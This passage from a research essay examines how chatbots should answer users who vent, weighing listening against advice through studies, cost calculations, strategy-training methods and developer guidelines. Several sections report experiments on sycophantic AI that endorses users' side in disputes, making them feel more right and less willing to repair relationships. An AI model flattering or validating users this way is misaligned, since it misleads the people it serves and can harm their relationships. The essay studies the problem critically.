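| Imagined dispute, with the supposed writer varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The researchers also analyzed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Three-quarters of those who had met with disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had met with approval.

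In the first experiment, half the replies were warm and human-sounding and half were neutral and machine-like. The tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair things. This is fairly reassuring about validation, because it suggests that the danger comes from what a reply approves of, and that a chatbot can be warm without increasing that danger.

The main weakness is that the experiments compare approval with disapproval, with no neutral condition. Some of the difference could come from disapproval making people more contrite, so the figures in the table don't isolate the effect of approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with an impartial one. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI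 didn't lead people to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results don't conflict.

The same project followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal topics every other day with a sycophantic, impartial or challenging AI, and others had no AI. People with the sycophantic AI reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those with the impartial one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small and the researchers had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure, but rating single replies would not reveal this kind of harm.

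Warning users that a chatbot might validate them even when they're wrong doesn't seem to help much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute with a model that treated their conduct as reasonable. The model also acknowledged their feelings and suggested no action unless they asked about one, so it was close to a listener who always takes the speaker's side. Some participants saw a banner with the warning. It slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but they felt just as understood, and it didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

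Withholding agreement can also make a chatbot seem less respectful. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated how much respect an AI had shown them on a five-point scale. An objective AI averaged 3.66 and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. A user who has just described a humiliating meeting may be especially likely to take even-handedness as disrespect, so a chatbot that declines to condemn the coworker has more reason to make clear that it takes the user's anger seriously.

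### Going over the same trouble

Listening can also go wrong when the conversation keeps returning to the same problems. Rose (2002), in *Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys*, introduced the term "co-rumination" for discussing problems at length, returning to them, speculating about them and dwelling on the bad feelings. Her study of 608 students in the third to ninth grades linked it to both closer friendships and more emotional difficulties.

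Later research is mixed. In *Co‐Rumination as a Moderator Between Best‐Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress*, teenagers who felt supported by a best friend had less anxiety, and those who co-ruminated had more. The two links were about equally strong, even after the researchers allowed for earlier distress. But they measured co-rumination at the same time as the later distress, so the distress may have led to the co-rumination. *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks* describes wide differences between teenagers, with some gaining better friendships and others becoming more depressed or anxious. Co-rumination may even protect some of them. *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* reports that the two were less strongly linked in young adolescents who co-ruminated.

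What the friends do next may matter more than how long they talk. *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* cites earlier research showing that co-rumination increases anger, sadness and nervousness, particularly when neither friend tries to turn to distraction or problem solving. If so, a listener who eventually helps the person move on to something else could prevent much of the harm.

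A chatbot could easily become a partner in co-rumination. It is available at any hour, has no troubles of its own to change the subject, and often ends its replies with a question that invites more of the same. A friend who had heard the coworker story six times would probably ask what the user was going to do about it. But these studies are about young people talking to each other, and part of co-rumination is that both friends get upset. Chi and colleagues call co-rumination a useful analogue for what chatbots might do, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim.

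### What the research on venting anger covers

Some research seems to show that venting itself is bad for people. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that calm the body, such as meditation, relaxation and yoga, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations on average. Activities that increase physical arousal had almost no effect overall (−0.02). Kjærvik and Bushman conclude that the findings don't support venting as a way to manage anger.

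The arousal-raising activities in this review included jogging, swimming, martial arts, weight training, ball sports, and punching or kicking an object. "Venting" in this sense is different from telling a chatbot about a bad day. Jogging made people angrier, while ball sports made them less angry. There were only seven results for punching and kicking, and they averaged a small reduction in anger that could easily be chance. The researchers searched for studies of "venting" and "journaling", among many other terms, but their breakdown by activity has no category for talking to a listener or writing about what happened. The review is therefore decent evidence that hitting a cushion doesn't help, but it provides no evidence on whether telling someone about your anger does.

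The case for calming activities is also weaker for people who have just been provoked. In studies that provoked participants, for instance by insulting an essay they had written, calming activities reduced anger and aggression by only 0.22 standard deviations, and the confidence interval just included zero. In the other studies, the reduction was 0.68. Kjærvik and Bushman write that reducing arousal worked "even when participants were provoked," but the 0.22 result doesn't support a claim that strong. The user who has just left the meeting is more like the provoked participants.

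### Comfort nobody asked for

A chatbot that applied the findings on calming activities too literally might answer the coworker story with a breathing exercise. In Chi and colleagues' scoring rules, the example reply for the top calming score begins, "Let's pause for a moment. Try taking a slow breath with me." That could help someone in a panic, but someone who is merely annoyed may find it condescending, much like being told to calm down, or hear it as a request to drop a reasonable complaint.

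There is some evidence that people want less comfort from an AI than from a friend. In the first experiment in their project on relationships, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on, then rate how important different kinds of support would be from either someone close to them or an AI. Participants rated emotional support as much less important from an AI, by 0.77 standard deviations, but rated practical advice and new perspectives about equally important from both. Comforting words that people would welcome from someone close to them may therefore seem out of place from an AI.

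In another of the experiments, however, 500 people talked briefly with three unlabeled AIs, one sycophantic, one impartial and one challenging, and a majority (54.6%) most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best. People may underestimate how much they would enjoy an AI's sympathy, or they may dislike only the clumsier kinds.

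The best-known company response so far dealt with flattery. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, an episode that Cheng and colleagues cite. Reducing flattery wouldn't necessarily reduce unwanted soothing, because soothing and endorsement vary almost independently. A model can refuse to say that the coworker is a thief and still tell an irritated user to breathe.

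### When a wish to be heard should not settle the matter

When someone writes "I just need to vent," a model should usually listen. Adults are entitled to decide what kind of conversation to have about their own lives, and they know far more about those lives than a chatbot does. This argument from autonomy deserves an answer even when there seems to be good reason to do more than listen.

The clearest exception is danger to the user. Suppose the user in the coworker story adds that they have been saving up pills. The model shouldn't reply with only another reflection, however accurate. It should ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide and whether they are safe now, and help them reach a crisis line or someone who can be with them. Clinicians routinely ask about suicide, and asking doesn't seem to put the idea into people's heads.

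Defenders of autonomy can reply that some people confide in a chatbot because it won't take over. If every mention of suicide brings the same hotline message, they may stop mentioning it and lose the one place where they spoke openly. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. She might have told nobody if the chatbot hadn't been available, but the people who could have gone to her in person didn't know about these thoughts.

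This objection is a good reason to change how a model intervenes, but not a good reason for it to avoid intervening. A model can ask about safety, give the number and then keep listening, instead of using the number to end the conversation.

The user's autonomy counts for less when the danger is to someone else, because that person hasn't agreed to the risk. Angry people say "I could kill them" without meaning it, and a model that treated every such remark as a threat would be useless and insulting. But if the user mentions a plan, a weapon, or a time and place, the model should stop sympathizing with the grievance, ask what the user intends to do, and urge them to stay away from the other person and get help.

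Listening alone can also be the wrong response when the user has overlooked a deadline, a less dramatic case but probably a more common one. Someone venting about a health insurer that refused to pay for surgery might mention that the denial letter has been in a drawer for five months. Many US health plans allow 180 days for an appeal, so this person may have about a month left. A chatbot that only listened would be kind, but the person could miss the deadline and go without the surgery.

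The model can mention in one sentence that insurance appeals often have a 180-day limit and that the date on the letter is worth checking, then return to what the user was saying. The user may already know the date and be too tired to keep fighting, which is a good reason not to offer a five-step plan for the appeal. But users can only choose to let a deadline pass if they know about it, so mentioning it respects their choice. If the deadline has already passed, the information can usually wait, unless the insurer would still accept a late appeal for a short time.

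The case for overriding the user is weakest when the same complaint comes back for weeks. Research on co-rumination gives some reason for concern, as does Nils and Rimé's film experiment, in which warmth alone left people just as upset two days later. But a widow may want to talk about her husband's death for a year, and there is nothing wrong with that. The coworker may also have taken credit for something new each week, which would make the fifth complaint different from the first. The user can judge much better than the model whether talking still helps.

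A model could reasonably point out, once, that the coworker has come up several weeks in a row and that little seems to have changed. The user can then decide whether to act. To do this, the model needs some record of earlier conversations. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the chat history reset every time, so the model could not detect a repeated complaint. People using the sycophantic version nevertheless felt more understood as the weeks went by.

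## What a model can do when it cannot tell

Danger and deadlines aside, a chatbot that receives only the coworker story has at least four reasonable ways to answer.

| Option | Reply to the coworker message |
|---|---|
| Reflect and wait | "Your manager loved it, and you were sitting there saying nothing. That's a hard meeting to get through." |
| Ask which help the user wants | "Do you want to work out what to do about this, or would you rather just talk about it?" |
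| Offer advice | "That's a hard meeting to get through. I have a thought about how to raise it with your manager, if you'd like it." |
| Do both at once | "That's a hard meeting to get through. You could email your manager the dated draft tonight." |

### The case for and against each option

People seem to value comfort whatever the problem, so reflecting back what the user said is seldom unwelcome. The user's next message may then show what they want. Someone who responds "So do I say something to my manager or not?" wants advice. But people who wanted a plan from the start have to ask for one. Some won't, especially those who ask for help indirectly, and they may conclude that the chatbot has nothing useful to offer.

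Waiting also works badly with people who say little. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight experienced counselors play difficult clients in conversations with Chinese chatbots. One recurring difficulty was clients who gave only minimal or vague answers. If a reflection gets "yeah, I guess," the reply gives the model little new information.

Asking whether the user wants advice or a listener is the most direct way to find out, and it lets the user refuse advice before hearing any. But the question can feel mechanical, and someone who has just described a humiliation may feel they have reached a help desk. In Jefferson and Lee's terms, the model is treating a troubles-telling as the start of a service encounter. Some users won't know the answer, some will want both, and some will be embarrassed to say they want comfort. The question will probably be better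 received if the model first reflects back what the user said and then asks in everyday words, but users will tire of a chatbot that asks after every bad day, however it phrases the question.

An offer of advice is less demanding, because the user can decline it by carrying on with the story. This works only if the chatbot holds the advice back until the user accepts. If it just adds "if you'd like" to a five-step plan, it has already given the advice. Even a proper offer suggests that the chatbot has seen a solution the user missed, and polite users may accept advice they don't want.

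Some evidence supports offering both comfort and advice. Anxious people in Shu and colleagues' study valued the two about equally, and Feng found that people rated advice higher when comfort came first. In *From Dyads to Groups* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a real problem of their own in a group chat with two AI agents, then rated how much the support had helped on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 5.0 when the first agent gave comfort and the second gave information, 4.9 when they swapped roles, 4.6 when both gave comfort, and 4.3 when both gave information.

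Hu and colleagues count this as support for mixing the two, but differences this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. There is firmer evidence that people felt less connected to two agents of the same kind than to two with no assigned role. Two agents also differ from a single reply that changes direction halfway through.

The counselors in Yang and colleagues' study complained about this kind of reply, in which brief empathy leads straight to advice. Ting and colleagues noticed a related problem in simulated counseling. A typical AI reply combined a reflection, an acknowledgment and a question, and the client usually responded only to the dominant part, for instance by answering the question and ignoring the reflection. A user who gets a sympathetic sentence and a suggestion about an email will probably respond to the suggestion, which turns the conversation to the email.

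### Putting costs on the mistakes

How sure a model should be before it advises depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose, for illustration, that advising someone who only wanted to be heard costs 4 points, withholding advice from someone who wanted it costs 2, and asking costs 0.5 whatever the user wants. Let p be the probability that the user wants advice, which a model could estimate from the message with Bayes' rule. The average costs are then:

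- listening: 2p
- advising: 4(1 − p)
- asking: 0.5

Asking beats listening when 2p > 0.5, or equivalently when p > 0.25. It beats advising when 4(1 − p) > 0.5, or equivalently when p < 0.875. The table applies these penalties to the invented probabilities from the earlier example about clues.

| Message | p | Listening | Asking | Advising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains swearing | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 2.92 |
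| Before looking for clues | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Contains "Should I" | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

A "Should I" question is barely enough evidence for the model to give advice without first asking what the user wants. Swearing falls just short of the evidence it needs to listen without asking. If the model couldn't ask, it should advise only when p, the probability that the user wants advice, is above two-thirds, because giving unwanted advice is twice as bad as withholding advice the user wants.

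Withholding advice may do more harm than this. The lower limit of the range is the harm of asking divided by the harm of withholding advice, so raising the latter from 2 to 4 halves the limit to 0.125. If the harm of withholding advice were 10, as it might be for someone with a month left to appeal an insurer's decision, asking would be better than listening even if the probability that the user wants advice were only 0.06. The upper limit stays the same because it depends only on the harms of asking and of unwanted advice.

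| Change to the example | Asking is best when p is between |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 and 0.875 |
| Withheld advice costs 4 | 0.125 and 0.875 |
| Withheld advice costs 0.8 | 0.625 and 0.875 |
| Asking costs 1 | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| One user in five can't say what they want, so the model has to guess | 0.31 and 0.84 |
| Comfort in the same reply halves the cost of unwanted advice | 0.25 and 0.75 |

The third row matters most for a chatbot. A penalty of 2 makes sense if the user leaves without the advice, but a user who wants it can usually ask in the next message, and then the only harm is a short delay. If that lowers the average penalty to 0.8, listening when the probability that the user wants advice is 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.48, slightly less than asking which they want. This is a good reason to answer the coworker story with a reflection, perhaps followed by an offer of advice for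 people who are slow to ask. The argument fails if the user is likely to send only one message.

The numbers are guesses. The penalty for asking is especially hard to estimate, and it presumably rises each time the model asks. If it exceeds about 1.33 and the other penalties keep their original values, asking is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is.

### Choosing again at every turn

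A chatbot that reflects first still has to decide what to do next. Ting and colleagues' AROMA framework describes how supporters make this choice over a conversation. Coders read each of the supporter's messages alongside the messages before and after it, and give it two labels. The first is the supporter's main action, which can be asking, repeating back, acknowledging or advising. The second is the type of support, either "nurturant," which attends to feelings and worth, or "action-facilitating," which provides knowledge or options.

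Some of the rules are simple tests. A message counts as repeating back if it would stop making sense once the coder swapped the person's details for unrelated ones. It counts as advising if removing the advice would leave nothing meaningful. Combining the labels gives eight roles, two of which were too rare to analyze.

| Role | Labels | In reply to the coworker message |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Ask, nurturant | "What was it like to sit there?" |
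| Suggesting | Ask, action-facilitating | "Is there anyone in HR you can take this to?" |
| Reflecting | Repeat back, nurturant | "You're upset with yourself for staying quiet." |
| Affirming | Acknowledge, nurturant | "That sounds really hard." |
| Reframing | Advise, nurturant | "Staying quiet once doesn't mean you always will." |
| Directing | Advise, action-facilitating | "Email your manager the dated draft tonight." |

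After two people agreed on the rules, a language model, DeepSeek-V3, applied them to the rest of the conversations. Its label for what the supporter did matched the human label in 81% of 79 test cases. Ting and colleagues tested it only on cases where both people had agreed, so it probably does worse on harder ones.

Human counselors explored in about half their messages and reflected in about a fifth. Ordinary people supporting one another affirmed in 42% of theirs, explored in 28% and directed in 17%. Someone who tells a general chatbot about a bad meeting may expect something closer to this ordinary support, which includes a fair amount of advice.

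The supporter changed roles in 62% of consecutive pairs of turns when both parties were human, 52% when an AI played both parts, and 36% when a person talked with an AI. The human–AI conversations mostly got stuck on exploring. An exploring message led to another one 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% between humans. If each choice depended only on the one before, a supporter who had just explored would explore three more times in a row in about 37% of human–AI cases and 10% of human–human cases. A user may find four open questions in a row as tiring as unwanted advice.

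The 36% figure may not describe AI supporters very well. In by far the largest dataset in the human–AI group, the supporters are human counselors, and a language model rewrote what their clients said. Ting and colleagues limited how much any one dataset could contribute to their main analysis, but this one may still have affected the result. In another dataset, the chatbot had instructions to practice motivational interviewing, which would discourage it from giving advice.

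Instructions like these probably also explain a result that seems to contradict the advice default. Most of the AI supporters were playing counselors or trained supporters, and their odds of directing rather than exploring were only about half those of human supporters. More worryingly for listening, their odds of reflecting rather than exploring were less than a tenth of those of human supporters.

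To bring AI supporters closer to the human pattern, Ting and colleagues steer them one message at a time:

1. From the human conversations, they estimate how often each role follows each other role in the early, middle and late parts. In counseling, for example, reflecting follows exploring about 30% of the time.
2. A classifier labels the role of the AI's last message.
3. The system draws the next role at random, using the human probabilities for that role and stage.
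4. It adds an instruction for the chosen role to the prompt, and the AI writes its message.

In 270 simulated conversations with DeepSeek-V3 as the supporter, steering brought the AI's mix of roles closer to the human mix than an ordinary prompt did. The gap, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (which is zero when two distributions are identical), was 70% to 85% smaller. Telling the model to vary its approach also narrowed the gap in counseling and peer support, but by less. The steered conversations drifted away from the human pattern toward the end.

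A model told to follow the human proportions would be expected to move closer to them. The random draw also does not depend on what the user has just said, so a user who finally asks "So what should I do?" could get a reflection. Human supporters change roles partly in response to the other person, but this method copies only how often they change. The test included no real users, so we don't know whether the steered conversations help anyone.

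### Training a model to choose a strategy

Researchers have also tried to improve the choice itself through training, mostly on conversations in which someone has labeled the supporter's strategy. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning shows a model which strategy to use but not why the alternatives would be worse. Their method builds examples of both:

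1. Start with one of 100 support conversations that ChatGPT had generated, and treat each point where the supporter speaks as a fork with eight possible strategies.
2. Have a language model rate how suitable each strategy is, then try out the promising ones. GPT-4o-mini writes both the supporter's message and the other person's response, and the conversation continues for a few turns.
3. Have a model score the supporter's messages for empathy, information, human-likeness and strategy, then pass the average back to the earlier choices that led there.
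4. Pair high-scoring choices with low-scoring alternatives at the same fork, and train on the pairs with direct preference optimization.

The third step keeps a running average of each fork's scores. If asking a question has averaged 0.4 over three tries and a fourth scores 0.8, the new average is (3 × 0.4 + 0.8) / 4, or 0.5. The search favors forks with high averages but also gives extra weight to ones it has seldom tried. For the coworker story, it might find that "How did you feel when your manager loved it?" leads to better conversations than "Maybe you could talk to your manager," and use the two as a training pair.

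Zhou and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, with a reward for both accuracy and confidence. After fine-tuning a model, they have it respond ten times at the same point in a conversation. Leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, the reward is:

- c + (1 − e / log 8), if at least one response uses the human supporter's strategy
- c + e / log 8, if none does

Here c is the share of responses that match the human's strategy, and e is the entropy of the ten choices, which measures how spread out they are. The entropy is zero if all ten use the same strategy and log 8 if they are spread evenly over all eight strategies.

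Suppose the human supporter asked a question. A model that asks a question seven times in ten tries and makes suggestions the other three has an entropy of 0.61, so its reward is 0.7 + (1 − 0.61/2.08), or about 1.41. A model that makes suggestions all ten times gets 0, while one that splits evenly between suggestions and reassurance gets 0.33, although it is also wrong every time. The reward therefore encourages a model to respond more consistently when it is sometimes right and to vary its responses when it never is.

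Both methods improved Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, the strategy score is averaged over strategies and has a maximum of 100, and bias measures how much the model overuses some strategies. The two teams used different tests, so their scores aren't comparable.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Strategy score | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: original | 29.8 | 1.18 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 31.3 | 2.65 |
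| After Chain-of-Strategy Optimization | 34.5 | 1.11 |
| Zhou and colleagues: original | 7.6 | 2.34 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 21.8 | 1.30 |
| After accuracy and confidence rewards | 24.3 | 1.03 |

Human judges also preferred replies from Zhao and colleagues' method to those from ordinary fine-tuning, finding them more acceptable in 68% of comparisons and less acceptable in 20%. The gains were less consistent on other models. One version of Gemma 2 became more biased with Chain-of-Strategy Optimization than with ordinary fine-tuning. On Qwen 2.5 7B, simpler reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right format and strategy matched the strategy score of Zhou and colleagues' method (26.3 against 26.2), but their method reduced bias much more.

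The scores also remain low, partly because the test accepts only the human supporter's choice. Neither method trains a model to recognize when it can't tell what a user wants. Zhou and colleagues' reward could even make this harder, since it pushes a model that is right part of the time to give the same kind of response every time.

Zhu and colleagues drop the assumption that each message should use only one strategy. In one of their methods, the model writes the whole message at once, with as many strategies as it needs. In the other, it adds one strategy at a time, up to three, and decides after each whether to stop. They then train the model to reason about the person's situation, thoughts and feelings before planning its support, and reward it for using a sequence of strategies similar to the human supporter's. For example, a model that reflects and then makes a suggestion gets half the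 reward for the sequence if the human reflected and then asked a question.

In 130 simulated conversations, GPT-5 played the distressed person and judged whether their distress had eased enough within ten turns. The model that used one strategy per message succeeded in 13.8%, and the best version of the new model succeeded in 40%. The two new methods succeeded in only 16% and 18% before the reasoning and reinforcement learning were added, and the one-strategy model never got that extra training, so most of the gain didn't come from combining strategies. The best version used several strategies in only about 8% of its messages, compared with 19% for human supporters.

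The test is also questionable, because GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model all scored zero as supporters, whereas Yang and colleagues found that large general models mostly did better than specialized support models. The improvement is probably real, since three human annotators ranked the new models' conversations above the one-strategy model's. But it is weak evidence for putting comfort and advice in the same reply.

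### Rewards for a whole conversation

CollabLLM, a training method that Shirley Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewards a reply based on how the conversation goes afterward. For each possible reply, a language model plays the user to simulate the rest of the conversation. The method scores the simulated conversations on measures including whether they achieved the user's goal and how much effort they took, then uses the average score as the reply's reward. In a study with 201 people, the trained model increased user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

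The people in that study were writing documents, not describing their troubles, but the method would apply easily to the coworker story. If the simulated user responds to a reflection by saying that the coworker is also a close friend, and the model uses this in its later advice, the reflection gets some of the credit. Deciding what counts as a good outcome is the hard part, because whether a person feels understood is much harder to score than a finished document.

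Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, apply a related idea to distress. Their method, AFlow, explores many possible conversations and estimates the value of each point in them by looking up to three turns ahead. It then trains the model so that, along any stretch of a conversation:

value at the end = value at the start × the probabilities of the strategies chosen in between

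Suppose the possible continuations of a conversation have a total value of 10, with 8 coming from those that begin with a question and 2 from those that begin with a suggestion. The model should then ask the question 80% of the time and make the suggestion 20% of the time. Because this proportional rule must hold over long stretches as well as single steps, a good result several turns later raises the probability of the early choices that led to it. The model also keeps some variety instead of always choosing the strategy that scored best.

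On ESConv, AFlow chose the same strategy as the human supporter 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.2% for Claude 3.5 and 58.4% for GPT-4o, neither of which had this training. The gain is modest, and the two general models are now old. Zou and colleagues also rely on a language model to judge empathy and the other qualities they reward.

All the methods that look ahead depend on how realistic their simulated users are. Yang and colleagues found that simulated users tend to explain their problems clearly, answer questions constructively and feel better within a few turns. Ting and colleagues found that supporters were also more likely to give directions or suggestions when an AI played the distressed person. A model trained with such users could learn that advice usually goes well because nobody in its training ever rejects it, which would be another reason for it to give advice by default.

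Yang and colleagues built a better simulated user, one who can be terse, resistant and reluctant to confide, and whose mood may worsen at any turn. Nearly all of the 17 systems they tested did substantially worse with this user than with a cooperative one. Training on conversations with the difficult user made smaller models more robust, though again they mainly got better at coping with simulated people.

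### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company uses it in training. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what a user wants, taking requests "neither too literally nor too liberally," and avoid assuming too much about what they "really" want. If a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask.

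The examples Askell and colleagues give of interpreting a request are mostly about editing and code, so applying them to the coworker story takes some judgment. A five-step plan seems to assume too much, and the story is ambiguous enough to justify a question. But Askell and colleagues don't tell Claude to listen before advising. They prefer judgment to fixed rules, and warn that a rule such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations could teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about the user.

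Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider needs that users haven't mentioned. If someone says their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, it can provide that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of it. Askell and colleagues also say that Claude should generally follow a company's instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics in its app, so the same message could get sympathy in one app and a polite refusal in another.

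OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the 2025 version, said that the default style was warm, empathetic and helpful, and that models could adapt it. In that version's section on mental health, OpenAI told models to help users feel heard and to encourage them to seek professional help when appropriate.

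OpenAI last announced changes on August 18, 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the update clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The listed changes don't include a rule for choosing between listening and advice.

In the system prompt it published for Claude 4 in May 2025, Anthropic told the model to be warm in emotional or advice-driven conversations, to avoid lists there unless the user asked for one, and to ask no more than one question per response. These instructions are sensible for the coworker story and would rule out the numbered five-step plan, but not the same five steps in a friendly paragraph. The prompt also groups emotional conversations with advice-driven ones, so Claude still has to work out which kind it is in.

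A system prompt could include an instruction such as "If someone describes something painful without asking for advice, respond to that first and offer suggestions only if they want them." Chiu and colleagues' experiment suggests that this would have some effect, since telling GPT-4 to hold back reduced its problem solving by nearly half. A developer would need to check that the model still gave practical help to frightened users who asked for it.

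### Settings and memory

A chatbot would have to guess less often if it knew what a user usually wanted. ChatGPT and Claude let users write standing instructions and can draw on earlier conversations. A user could write, "When I'm upset, let me talk before you suggest anything," and the chatbot would only have to follow that instruction.

Few people are likely to think to write such an instruction before they need it. An app could instead ask, after a difficult conversation, whether the user would like the same approach next time. By then the user has seen a specific reply and can probably explain better what was wrong with it.

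Memory can help with users who never state a preference. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.6 that a distressed user wants advice, and gives this as much weight as five past conversations, in three of which the person wanted advice. If this user wanted advice in one of eight earlier conversations, the estimate becomes (3 + 1) / (5 + 8), or 0.31. With the original penalties, the model should still ask. If the user had not wanted advice in any of the eight, the estimate would be 0.23 and the model could listen without asking.

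But the model may have misread those earlier conversations. A user who says "thanks, that's helpful" to a list of tips may just be being polite, and one who stops replying may have got what they needed. Memory could also make the model more sycophantic if it records that a user responds well to being told that others are to blame. Users should be able to see and correct what the model has inferred about them, although some will find it unsettling to read that they "usually want comfort."

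Preferences also vary with the problem. The writers in Shu and colleagues' study valued advice more when they were anxious than when they were sad, and a person who wants to be heard after a quarrel at work may want clear steps after a diagnosis. A note such as "likes to talk first about problems at work" is therefore safer than "doesn't like advice." If the user then writes "What should I do?", the chatbot should answer the question, regardless of its notes.
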